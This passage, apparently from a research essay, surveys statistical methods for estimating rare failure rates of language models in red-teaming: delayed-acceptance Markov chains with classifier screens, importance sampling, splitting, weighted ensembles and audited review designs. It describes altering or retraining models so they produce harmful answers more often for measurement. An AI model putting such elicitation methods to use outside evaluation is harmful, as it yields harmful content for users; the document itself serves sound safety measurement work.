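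*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar errors in simulations. The cross-entropy method adjusts a sampling distribution step by step to produce more failures. In a two-dimensional problem with two important groups of failures, it found only one group when the sampling distribution was a single bell curve. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Using two bell curves largely solved the problem, but choosing two requires some idea of how many groups there are.

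Arief and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car following a human driver who changes speed unpredictably. Plain sampling found no crashes, so the true crash rate was unknown. Splitting and the single bell curve gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher ones. Since those two methods could also miss crashes, Arief and colleagues concluded that the lower estimates were too low, so their stability was not evidence that they were right.

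One solution is to use a classifier that never misses a failure. This assumes that if certain conditions cause a crash, more extreme conditions do too. Each test that doesn't cause a crash then shows that all milder conditions are safe, and the method treats everything else as a possible failure. This gives an upper bound on the crash rate, though the bound may be much too high if the classifier is weak. Prompts have no such ordering, since adding a threatening sentence to a harmful request might make a model either comply or refuse.

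A red team can check whether its chain connects the kinds of failure it already knows by starting one chain from each kind, including those that people found without the proxy, and seeing whether every chain reaches the other kinds. If some don't, the runs are too short or the proxy is preventing the chains from moving between kinds. To discover an unknown kind of failure, the team has to review inputs chosen without the proxy.

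## How much costly review does delayed acceptance save?

Delayed acceptance requires less review per step of the chain, but the chain also moves less often, so a team needs more steps for the same precision. The method reduces total review only if the saving per step outweighs the extra steps.

Let one exact review cost 1. Call the cost of scoring a candidate with the proxy δ, and call the share of candidates that pass the screen a₁. Then

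average cost per step = δ + a₁.

Ordinary Metropolis-Hastings reviews every candidate, so each step takes 1 unit of work. Running the target model counts towards the review if the proxy reads only the prompt, and towards δ if the proxy reads the response.

The loss of precision follows from a theorem called the Peskun ordering. Suppose two chains are in detailed balance with the same distribution. If the first moves between every pair of different states at least as often as the second, its asymptotic variance is no larger, whatever quantity the team is estimating. Delayed acceptance's two tests in a row never accept a candidate more often than the single test in ordinary Metropolis-Hastings, so Banterle and colleagues conclude that delayed acceptance never has a lower variance per step when both methods use the same proposals.

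Suppose the proxy costs 0.001 of a review, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and the chain moves on 5% of steps instead of 8%. A step costs 0.101, which is 9.9 times less than before, but the chain moves only 0.625 times as often. If we take movement as a rough stand-in for precision, the net gain is 9.9 × 0.625, or about 6. In general,

gain = (acceptance with the screen ÷ acceptance without it) ÷ (δ + a₁).

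The table shows how this gain changes with the proxy's quality. Without a screen, the chain moves on 8% of steps in every row.

| Proxy | Cost of proxy | Pass the screen | Accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.001 | 8% | 8% | 12.3 |
| As in the example | 0.001 | 10% | 5% | 6.2 |
| Scores failures less evenly | 0.001 | 10% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Passes more harmless inputs | 0.001 | 30% | 5% | 2.1 |
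| Costs half a review | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Uneven and passes more harmless inputs | 0.001 | 30% | 2% | 0.8 |

Even with a free and perfect proxy, the gain from the same proposals is at most 1 divided by the ordinary acceptance rate, because the chain cannot accept more candidates than pass the screen. This limit is 12.5 in the example, but only 3.3 if small edits to a failing prompt produce another failure 30% of the time.

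These figures also leave out the reviews needed to train the proxy. Suppose ordinary Metropolis-Hastings would take 12,000 reviews and a sixfold gain reduces this to 2,000. If the team must first label 5,000 inputs for training, the total is 7,000 and the gain falls to 1.7. With 10,000 training labels, there is no gain unless the team can reuse the proxy for later tests.

### When movement overstates precision

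Movement is a good stand-in for precision if the screen slows all moves equally. If the proposals in the example are fresh draws, the asymptotic variance rises from 24 times to 39 times the variance of a single draw from the failure distribution. The gain is then 6.1, almost the same as the estimate from movement.

But a screen usually slows some moves much more than others. In the earlier example, the proxy flags 160 of 200 failures and gives every other input the minimum score of 0.01. The screen lowers the average acceptance rate from 0.2% to 0.14% and sends 22.5% of candidates to review, so the formula gives a gain of 3. However, most accepted moves are between flagged failures. A round trip between flagged and unflagged failures takes about 22 times as many reviews as without the screen.

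Real applications can show a similar discrepancy. Banterle and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 100 parameters to a million simulated data points, using a subset of the data as the proxy. Delayed acceptance was 56 times as efficient as ordinary Metropolis-Hastings when measured by the average squared distance the chain moved per unit of computing time, but 5.5 times as efficient when measured by effective sample size. A red team should therefore measure the effective sample size per review for the quantity it wants to report.

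### Longer steps

The limit on the gain assumes that the proposals stay the same, but screening makes it worthwhile to propose bigger changes. The chain rejects most of them, usually after computing only the proxy score, and the ones it accepts move it further.

Banterle and colleagues work out the best step length for a perfect proxy. They assume that the chain samples many independent continuous quantities and proposes normally distributed steps from its current position. They define efficiency as the average squared distance moved per step, divided by the average cost of a step. It is proportional to

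a × z² ÷ (δ + a),

where z is proportional to the step length and a, the acceptance rate, is the chance that a standard normal variable falls further than z from zero. Without a screen, every step costs 1, so the efficiency is proportional to a × z². This is highest at an acceptance rate of about 23%. Maximising both formulas gives the following results.

| Cost of proxy | Best acceptance rate | Step length compared with no screen | Gain |
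|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.4 times | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.9 times | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.35% | 2.5 times | 20 |

If the step length stayed the same, the gain could not exceed 4.3 in any row.

Sherlock, Thiery and Golightly (2015), in *Efficiency of delayed acceptance random walk Metropolis algorithms*, extend the theory to imperfect proxies by treating the proxy's error as a random function. They somewhat arbitrarily require a threefold gain to justify the extra programming. By that standard, the proxy has to be at least 10 times faster than the exact calculation, and very accurate if it is only 10 times faster. If the exact calculation is itself a noisy estimate, the proxy has to be about 30 times faster.

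They tested the theory on a ten-dimensional normal distribution, with steps twice the usual length and a proxy assumed to take 1% of the time of an exact calculation. The best proxy, which had the right centre and about the right width, gave a gain of 5.3. Moving its centre by 0.6 standard deviations in each dimension reduced the gain to 1.9. Errors in width mattered less unless the proxy was much too wide, which reduced the gain to 1.2. A proxy that was much too narrow still gave a gain of 3.1. That doesn't show that narrow proxies are safe, because Sherlock and Lee's result about infinite variance concerns the rare occasions when a chain gets far from the centre.

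The table below lists gains in effective sample size per unit of computing time.

| Application | Costly part | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Using all million data points | 5.5 | Banterle and colleagues |
| Normal model with 10 unknowns | Derivatives used in the proposals | About 8 | Banterle and colleagues |
| Mixture of three normal distributions | The prior distribution | 5 or 10, depending on the method of averaging | Banterle and colleagues |
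| Predator-prey model | Estimates from repeated simulation | 8.2 | Sherlock and colleagues |

In the predator-prey model, most of the gain came from the longer steps. With the step length that suited the ordinary algorithm, delayed acceptance was only 1.8 times as efficient as that algorithm. Making the steps about 3.3 times as long raised its relative efficiency to 8.2, although the chain then accepted only 0.27% of candidates instead of 7%.

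None of these applications involves prompts or yes-or-no verdicts, so a red team shouldn't adopt their acceptance rates as targets. Sherlock and colleagues advise against aiming for a particular rate even in the setting their theory covers, because the best rate depends heavily on the details. In one case, a 10% increase in step length reduced the share of candidates passing the screen by 26%. They recommend short trial runs with several step lengths. A red team could do the same by comparing proposals that rewrite one word, one sentence or half of the prompt.

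### Weighting instead of a second test

The same proxy can save reviews in another way. Vihola, Helske and Franks (2016), in *Importance sampling type estimators based on approximate marginal MCMC*, run the whole chain on the approximation and correct the results afterwards. For a red team, the method would work as follows:

1. Run an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings chain on the distribution proportional to p(x)g(x). This requires no review.
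2. Review inputs that the chain visited, and give each one the weight f(x)/g(x).
3. To estimate the share of failures that involve chemistry, say, divide the total weight of the chemistry failures by the total weight of all failures.

Harmless inputs get a weight of zero, and failures with low scores get large weights because the chain visits them less often. As with delayed acceptance, the estimate is consistent only if every failure has a positive score.

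Unlike delayed acceptance, this method can also estimate the failure rate. The team multiplies the average weight by the average proxy score under p(x), as in the earlier identity for weighted populations.

The team also has more freedom in choosing what to review. It can skip the warm-up period and review only every fiftieth state. If the chain stayed at one input for many steps, the team can review that input once and multiply its weight by the number of steps.

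Either weighting or delayed acceptance can have the lower variance, by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the problem. Franks and Vihola (2017) show this with three-state examples in *Importance sampling correction versus standard averages of reversible MCMCs*. In one example, the approximation puts most of its probability on a state that is impossible under the true distribution, so a chain run on the approximation spends most of its time on useless samples. If that state has 99% of the approximation's probability, weighting has 100 times the variance of delayed acceptance. In the other, the true distribution has two likely states separated by an unlikely one. Delayed acceptance with small steps rarely moves between the likely states, whereas a chain run on a uniform approximation does so easily.

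Franks and Vihola also prove a limit on how much worse weighting can be. If c is the largest ratio of the true probability of a state to its approximate probability, then

V with weighting ≤ c × (V with delayed acceptance + V₀),

where V₀ is again the variance of a single draw from the true distribution. In the example with 160 flagged and 40 unflagged failures, c is about 1,600, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The comparison also counts steps instead of reviews, and the two methods may need different numbers of reviews per step.

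Suppose the team in that example wants to estimate the share of failures that the proxy misses, which is 20%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Delayed acceptance with fresh draws would need about 1.4 million reviews. Weighting would need about 80,000 if the chain runs long enough between reviewed inputs to make them nearly independent. It needs fewer because it reviews an unflagged failure once and gives it a large weight, which avoids the long runs of reviews that delayed acceptance needs at such failures. Plain sampling would need only about 32,000 reviews, so neither method saves reviews for this estimate.

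### Reviewing in parallel

In delayed acceptance, the chain can't continue until each verdict is in, so reviews must happen one at a time. A run with 2,000 reviews of two minutes each takes at least 67 hours, however many reviewers are available. With weighting, the reviews begin after the chain has finished, so 20 reviewers can split the same number of reviews and finish in under three and a half hours.

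In experiments by Vihola and colleagues, weighting did slightly better than delayed acceptance when they used little or no parallel computing, and its advantage grew as they used more. But Franks (2019) notes in *Markov chain Monte Carlo importance samplers for Bayesian models with intractable likelihoods* that researchers have rarely used such weighted estimators in practice.

A team can partly avoid the wait by running several delayed-acceptance chains at once, but each chain then needs its own warm-up period. Banterle and colleagues also suggest prefetching for computers with several processors. While one processor runs the chain, the others calculate exact values for the states it is likely to evaluate next. Reviewers could similarly assess several candidates at once, assuming the chain will stay where it is. In the example above, only about 5% of reviews move the chain while it is among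 flagged failures, so a team reviewing ten candidates at a time would have to discard some verdicts in about four batches out of ten.

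## What has been tried on language models?

Delayed acceptance has so far shown measured gains on problems such as logistic regression and predator-prey models. The nearest thing to a test on language models is a small study that adds a screen to Wu and Hilton's sampler. Most other researchers who measure rare failures have tried to save work by changing how they draw prompts or responses.

Wu and Hilton vary the prompt and make the model deterministic, while several later studies fix the prompt and sample many responses. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model fail 10% of the time and the others never do, so that θ is one in 100,000. Sampling many responses to fixed prompts will find no failures unless those prompts include one that can cause them, and a method that tries each prompt only once will usually get a safe response even when it reaches such a prompt.

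### A Markov chain that looks for rare prompts

Wu and Hilton counted a failure when a small model's top choice for the next token (word-piece) was a chosen target token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python, and Spanish tokens. Prompts had 21 to 34 tokens. A few were fixed, and the rest were drawn at random, independently of one another. For each model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities of being the top choice between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

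Their Markov chain samples from the tilted distribution described earlier, which is proportional to p(x)·exp(s(x)/T). The score s(x) is the target token's logit, the raw number that the model computes for a token before it picks the highest. Each step runs as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current prompt.
2. Use the gradient to predict how each possible replacement token would change the score.
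3. Draw a replacement, favouring tokens that are common under p(x) and that should raise the score.
4. Run the model on the new prompt, then accept or reject it with the Metropolis-Hastings ratio.

Step 4 takes most of the computation because the ratio includes the probability of proposing the reverse change. That probability depends on the gradient at the new prompt, so the program has to run the model forwards and backwards on every candidate.

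Wu and Hilton ran 32 chains in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048. Each prompt that produces the target token is weighted by p(x)/q(x) = Z·exp(−s(x)/T), so the prompts that the chain oversamples most count least. (The last line of their pseudocode inverts this weight; the correct form follows from the definition of q(x).) They estimated Z from the same samples, so the result is a biased ratio estimate.

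To compare methods, they used the Itakura-Saito loss:

loss = θ/estimate − ln(θ/estimate) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they fitted to known true probabilities. The table gives the average losses after this adjustment.

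| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling with the Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The chain did best on the two larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a method that treats each token separately cannot exploit.

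Even so, the chain's estimates were rough. A method whose estimates were always 11 times too high, or always 3.8 times too low, would have a loss of 1.48. On the four-layer model, the loss ranged from 0.55 for prompts of the form "A for American R for Return" to 2.30 for strings of capitalised Python names. The best constant guess had a loss of 2.49 on those strings. A team measuring an unknown failure rate would also lack the true probabilities needed to fit the curve.

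### Adding a screen to the chain

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up this chain with delayed acceptance. Their poster describes a lightweight gradient-based test that discards unpromising replacement tokens before the model runs on the new prompt. Candidates that pass go on to a Metropolis-Hastings test.

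Cao and colleagues compared the two versions on 350 known probabilities. On the one-layer model, the screen reduced running time by 16.4%, with a similar mean squared error. It also saved time on the two- and four-layer models. On GPT-2, the estimates were far from the true probabilities both with and without the screen, so the screen probably wasn't the cause. The researchers suspect that with probabilities near 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls, the chain rarely reached the prompts that mattered.

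A 16.4% reduction makes the program about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the threefold gain that Sherlock and colleagues wanted before doing the extra programming. One likely reason is that the original chain already uses the gradient to choose its proposals, so a screen based on the gradient adds little information. Another is that a one-layer model takes very little time to run. Neither reason would apply to a separate classifier that screens prompts for a human reviewer, so the small gain is weak evidence about that use.

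The poster does not give the formula for the second test. This matters because a second test that did not divide out the screen's influence would bias the result. With a fixed proxy, g(x), the chain would sample from q(x)g(x) instead of q(x). The weights would remove the tilt but not the proxy, so in a long run the estimate would approach

θ × (average g(x) over failures) ÷ (average g(x) over all prompts).

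If failures scored 20 times as high as the average prompt, the estimated failure rate would be 20 times too high. A screen based on the gradient depends on the current prompt, so its effect would be harder to predict. The correction for such screens needs the gradient at the new prompt. The original chain already computes that gradient for every candidate it evaluates, so the correction should add almost no computation.

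The similar error doesn't show that the correction was right. If Cao and colleagues averaged the squared errors of the probabilities themselves, the most common tokens would dominate the average. An estimate that is 50% off at a true probability of 10⁻⁵ adds about 3,000 times as much to it as one that is ten times too high at 10⁻⁸. Checking detailed balance on a few pairs of prompts would be more informative.

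### Learning which prompts cause failures

Kim and colleagues also vary the prompt, but they learn a sampling distribution instead of running a chain. Their prompts are arithmetic problems with blanks for names and numbers. At first, all values for a given blank are equally likely. After each batch of problems, the cross-entropy method raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, and importance weights later correct for the change.

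The method uses the clustering of failures described earlier. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem.

The gain depends on how concentrated the failures are. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes the model makes consistently. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, increasing the vote from 4 answers to 16 raised the gain from 3.7 to 16.4. The method could also distinguish models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On that template, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model run with little reasoning, and 0.0614% for Qwen.

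The algorithm can't start learning until a batch contains a failure. At a failure rate of 0.0254%, a batch of 1,000 problems has no failures 78% of the time, and the algorithm then leaves its distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. Each template had only about 100,000 versions, so they could run them all to find the failures. Nobody can run every possible jailbreak prompt, because jailbreaks aren't made by filling in a short list of blanks.

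### Estimating without finding a failing prompt

A search has to find failures before it can estimate their probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Delayed acceptance has the same limit as search, because its chain has to start from a known failure.

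Their method of recombined activations is meant to avoid the search. It records the model's internal activations on n prompts just before the model computes its scores, and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 prompts, this gives over four billion combinations. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case some combinations are activations that no real prompt would produce.

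Parulekar and Liu found that this method tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their alternative applies splitting to the activations. Its severity score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, which provides the intermediate grades that a yes-or-no verdict lacks. A Markov chain moves the activations towards a positive score while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that distribution fits. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates for hexadecimal strings to its poor fit in the tails.

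Which method did better depended on the loss. Splitting beat recombination at all three model sizes when Parulekar and Liu measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, which treats an estimate ten times too high the same as one ten times too low. Recombination could do better under the Itakura-Saito loss, because that loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. A team deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side, but it should make that choice knowingly.

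Both methods work only for failures that a program can detect from the model's final activations, so they can't replace a chemist who reads a whole response.

### Sampling responses to a fixed prompt

Most of the 2026 studies fix the prompt and estimate how often random responses to it are harmful. This makes importance sampling easier, because the target model supplies the probability of any response. Sampling many responses also exposes failures that a single response per prompt would miss. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

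Angell and colleagues sample responses from a version of the target model altered to give harmful answers more often. They compute the difference between the target model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and add it to the activations during generation. They then use importance weights to correct for the change.

If the altered model wrote the whole response, small differences between the two models at each token could multiply into extreme weights. To limit this, the researchers can mix the altered model's predictions with the target model's, or let the altered model write only the opening and have the target model finish. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

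Estimates from 1,000 altered responses per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. But the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so it cannot confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the method estimated Phi-4's failure rate at 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to check that figure.

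In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested the method mainly on a harmless event, the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the response. They could measure its true probability accurately by adding up the model's probability of writing the token next at each step. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training.

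Yang and colleagues also explain what can go wrong with such a sampler. Let r be the share of its responses that show the event, and let D measure how far the mix of events it produces differs from the original model's mix. With N responses, the squared relative standard error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Training can easily raise r by concentrating on a few ways of producing the event, but this increases D. Yang and colleagues guide the training with a score that the program can compute before any event has occurred. They conclude that the score needs high recall but not high precision. False positives waste samples, while events the score misses are rarely sampled and get very large weights when they are. The same is true of a proxy in delayed acceptance.

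The results suggest that D was still large. For an average event on GPT-2, 95% of estimates, each using 128 responses, were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. If half the responses had shown the event and the mix had been perfect, the standard error would have been only 9% of the true value.

### Copying promising responses

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They generate many responses at once and pause at set points to group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to end in a failure. They then copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if two responses with a total weight of 0.01 become 20, each of the 20 gets a weight of 0.0005.

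Like splitting with fixed thresholds, this gives an unbiased estimate for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes the estimate noisier. On a story prompt that led to toxic text about once in 80,000 responses, grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because it is hard to predict from the first few words of a story how toxic it will become.

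Liu and colleagues also compared each method's average estimate with a reference rate, but the reference was too noisy to rank the methods. It came from about a million ordinary responses, which at that failure rate contain about 13 failures, so its standard error is about 28%. The average of 40 runs of their best method has a standard error of about 25%. The difference between reported errors of 1% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

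They then tried three harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 responses per run. These failures were not very rare. On a disinformation request that succeeded 2.6% of the time, their estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs, while plain sampling would have a standard error of 0.50 points. On a request about illegal goods that succeeded 0.25% of the time, their estimates varied less than half as much as plain sampling, though this is based on only five runs.

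With this method, a team can reuse its sample after changing its definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, which raised the reference rate from 0.0044% to 0.029%. The old weighted responses gave new estimates between 0.0285% and 0.033%. Responses from Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.012%, because the model had been altered to produce failures under the old definition. A delayed-acceptance chain has a similar weakness, since its sample contains only inputs that were failures under the old definition.

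### A Markov chain over responses

Among the studies of random responses, the one by Dorman and colleagues is the closest to delayed acceptance, because it uses Metropolis-Hastings. They looked for children's stories with unusually high reading ages. Their chains sampled from a series of increasingly tilted distributions, and they combined all the samples into one estimate of how common each reading age was.

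With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the chains gave much narrower error bars than plain sampling for the rarest stories. Sampling with the chains also revealed a failure that nobody was looking for, in which the model could get stuck repeating the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The reading-age formula treated the repetition as one very long, difficult word. But when Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some estimates for the rarest stories changed by nearly their whole value. They concluded that those estimates were probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

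Yang and colleagues tested this chain on their own events, and it found none of those with true probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain's proposals, which change part of the current response, making isolated kinds of failure hard to reach. A screen would not help, because it can only reject proposals. A team using delayed acceptance on responses would therefore need to improve the proposals before the classifier.

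### Comparing the savings

The reported savings are hard to compare because they refer to different events, models and measures of work.

| Study | What varies | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Prompts | 16.4% less running time than the chain without a screen |
| Kim and colleagues | Arithmetic prompts | Up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses | 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling |
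| Liu and colleagues | Responses | 2.2 times fewer responses than plain sampling, on one prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses | Over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, for events below 10⁻⁷ |

Estimating the rate of a very rare failure can take more responses than estimating that of a more common one, even after a much larger reduction in sample size. For a relative standard error of 10%, plain sampling needs about ten billion responses at a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, and an 800-fold reduction still leaves 12.5 million. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, it needs about a million, and a 15-fold reduction leaves 67,000. Computers can judge that many responses in either case, but both numbers are too large for human reviewers.

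Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared several samplers on the same tasks. They generated 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, one billion in all, and used simple text patterns to label behaviours such as swearing or switching language. This gave them large samples from what is here called the failure distribution, for 21 tasks with failure rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. They then measured how closely each sampler's failures matched these samples.

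No sampler was accurate and also took little computation to build. Special system prompts and altered activations took little computation, but they improved little beyond about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving the results as data was added and matched the other two methods after about a million runs, but collecting those examples requires the sampling that the method was supposed to avoid. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly did better than training on real examples.

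The mismatches were sometimes too large for importance weights to correct in practice. In one example, a sampler that used a selected system prompt assigned typical real failures a probability about 70 billion times too low. The mismatch often shrank greatly when the original model finished each response, which supports that part of Angell and colleagues' design.

Xun and colleagues did not test a Markov chain. Their rules require every sampler to report the probability that it produces any given response, which a Metropolis-Hastings chain generally can't do. So the benchmark does not show whether, for the same amount of work, delayed acceptance would match the failure distribution better than the samplers they tested.

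### The missing test on jailbreaks

None of these studies uses a classifier to screen jailbreaks on a large model before a costly review and then corrects for the classifier's errors. Angell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues study harmful requests, but they use a language model to judge every finished response. They save work by generating fewer responses, so they have not measured how many reviews a screen would make unnecessary.

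A team could combine the two approaches by screening the responses of an altered model, but each reduces the benefit of the other. If 30% of the altered model's responses are harmful, even a perfect classifier can cut the number of reviews by a factor of at most 3.3. A good classifier can cut reviews by a much larger factor on the unaltered model, where perhaps one response in 10,000 is harmful.

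A first test could run without human reviewers, because Xun and colleagues have released all one billion of their labelled responses. A researcher could train a classifier on a small share of the labels, hide the rest, and run a delayed-acceptance chain that uses the remaining responses as fresh proposals. Each label the chain looked up would count as one review. On a task with a failure rate of 0.1%, the 50 million responses contain about 50,000 failures, enough to compare the chain's sample with the true failure distribution and to count the reviews it needed. The researcher could also measure how much worse the result gets when the classifier gives some failures very low scores. But a classifier can learn to spot a swear word much more easily than a dangerous synthesis route, so the test would probably overstate how many reviews the method would save on real jailbreaks.

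## Is it simpler to review a random share of the rejected inputs?

A team can also correct for a fallible classifier without running a Markov chain. It draws a pool of inputs from p(x), scores them all, and gives each one a chance of review that depends on its score but is never zero. It then weights each confirmed failure by one divided by its chance of review. If the team reviews every flagged input and a random one in 50 of the rejected ones, each failure it finds counts once if the input was flagged and 50 times if it was rejected.

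Call the chance of review r(x). An input adds f(x)/r(x) to the total if the team reviews it and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds

r(x) × f(x)/r(x) + (1 − r(x)) × 0 = f(x).

The average of f(x) over inputs from p(x) is θ, so the total divided by the size of the pool is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for any pool size. This holds even if the proxy is inaccurate, as long as the team knows r(x) for each input it reviews and r(x) is positive wherever the target model can fail.

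Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator, also called inverse-probability weighting, in 1952. It gives the failure rate directly, which delayed acceptance cannot do, and reviewers can work in parallel. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that output their own confidence. People can use that confidence to choose which answers to check, but the estimate has to come from the sampling design.

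### Dividing up the reviews

In the running example, the proxy flags 160 of the 200 failures in a pool of 100,000 inputs, along with 1,996 harmless inputs. Suppose the team can afford 4,156 reviews, enough for all 2,156 flagged inputs and an audit of 2,000 rejected ones. If it decides independently whether to review each input, the variance of the estimated number of failures is

sum over all failures of (1/r(x) − 1).

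A failure adds nothing to the variance if the team is certain to review it, but adds 49 if its chance of review is 2%. The table compares three ways of using the same budget.

| Design | Flagged inputs reviewed | Rejected inputs reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 90 | about 4,070 | 68 |
| All flagged inputs, plus an audit | 2,156 | 2,000 | 44 |
| Best split | about 950 | about 3,200 | 37 |

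The best split makes the chance of review, r(x), proportional to the square root of the expected failure rate. A small increase in r(x) lowers 1/r(x) in proportion to 1/r(x)², so an extra review is worth the expected failure rate divided by r(x)². Once this value is the same for all inputs, the team can't improve its plan by moving reviews from some inputs to others. Flagged inputs fail about 180 times as often as rejected ones, so they should have about 13 times the chance of review, or 44% against 3.3%. This is a form of Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling. A team needs a rough idea of the failure rate among rejected inputs to use it, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate noisier.

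Even with the best split, a single run of this size has a standard error of 37 failures, almost as large as the bias that the method removes, which is the 40 failures a gate would miss. More reviews reduce this standard error but not the gate's bias. The number of failures in the pool also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 14, but this raises the second design's total error only from 44 to 46.

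A better proxy helps far more than extra reviews. If its recall rises to 99%, the rejected inputs contain only two failures. The best split is then to review every flagged input, and the standard error falls to 10 with about the same budget. At 80% recall, the team would need about 30,000 reviews to reach that standard error.

The next table assumes that the pool is very large, the failure rate is 0.2%, the false positive rate is 2% and the team uses the best split.

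| Recall | Reviews for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| No proxy | 50,000 |
| 80% | 16,500 |
| 90% | 10,200 |
| 95% | 6,700 |
| 99% | 3,000 |
| 100% | 1,100 |

The method also works well for estimating the share of failures that the proxy misses, the task on which delayed acceptance did worst. With the best division of reviews between flagged and rejected inputs, it needs about 29,000 reviews for a standard error of 5 percentage points. Plain sampling needs slightly more, and delayed acceptance needs 1.4 million.

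### When the audit finds no failures

An audit of 2,000 rejected inputs has a chance of about (1 − 2,000/97,844)⁴⁰, or 44%, of missing all 40 failures. When it misses them all, the team estimates 160 failures, the same as with a gate. In another 37% of runs, the audit finds one failure, which counts as 49, and the team estimates 209. In the remaining runs, it finds at least two, and the team estimates 258 or more.

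The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the audit finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval goes from 160 to 160. As a result, the interval contains the true number in only 56% of runs.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the relevant ones and want to know how many they missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied samples from both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents. In simulations resembling large legal searches, the usual 95% intervals for recall contained the true value 86% of the time on average. For one real search, the interval's upper limit was 107%. Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own search and report only a point estimate have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely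 to include a document they missed.

A safer interval includes every number of missed failures that would not make the audit's result too surprising. If the rejected inputs contained 178 failures, an audit of 2,000 of them would still find none about 2.5% of the time, and with more failures it would find none less often. So when the audit finds none, an exact 95% interval for the missed failures runs from 0 to 178, which puts the total between 160 and 338 and the pool's failure rate between 0.16% and 0.34%. If the audit finds one failure, the interval for the total runs from 162 to about 430.

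*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a fast way to compute exact intervals with the smallest possible average size. If the team reviews only some of the flagged inputs, it can compute a 97.5% interval for each group, then add the two lower limits and add the two upper limits. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) combines two intervals in this way to compare the groups in an experiment.

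Exact intervals are often wider than necessary. Webber recommends a Bayesian alternative that starts from a fixed prior for each group (a beta-binomial distribution with both parameters set to one half) and updates it with the sample. Its 95% intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time on average in all three of his simulated settings. When an audit in the running example finds no failures, this method gives an upper limit of about 120 missed failures, so the interval for the proxy's recall is 57% to 100%. Coverage can be lower than the average in particular cases, so a team that needs a guaranteed confidence level should use the exact interval.

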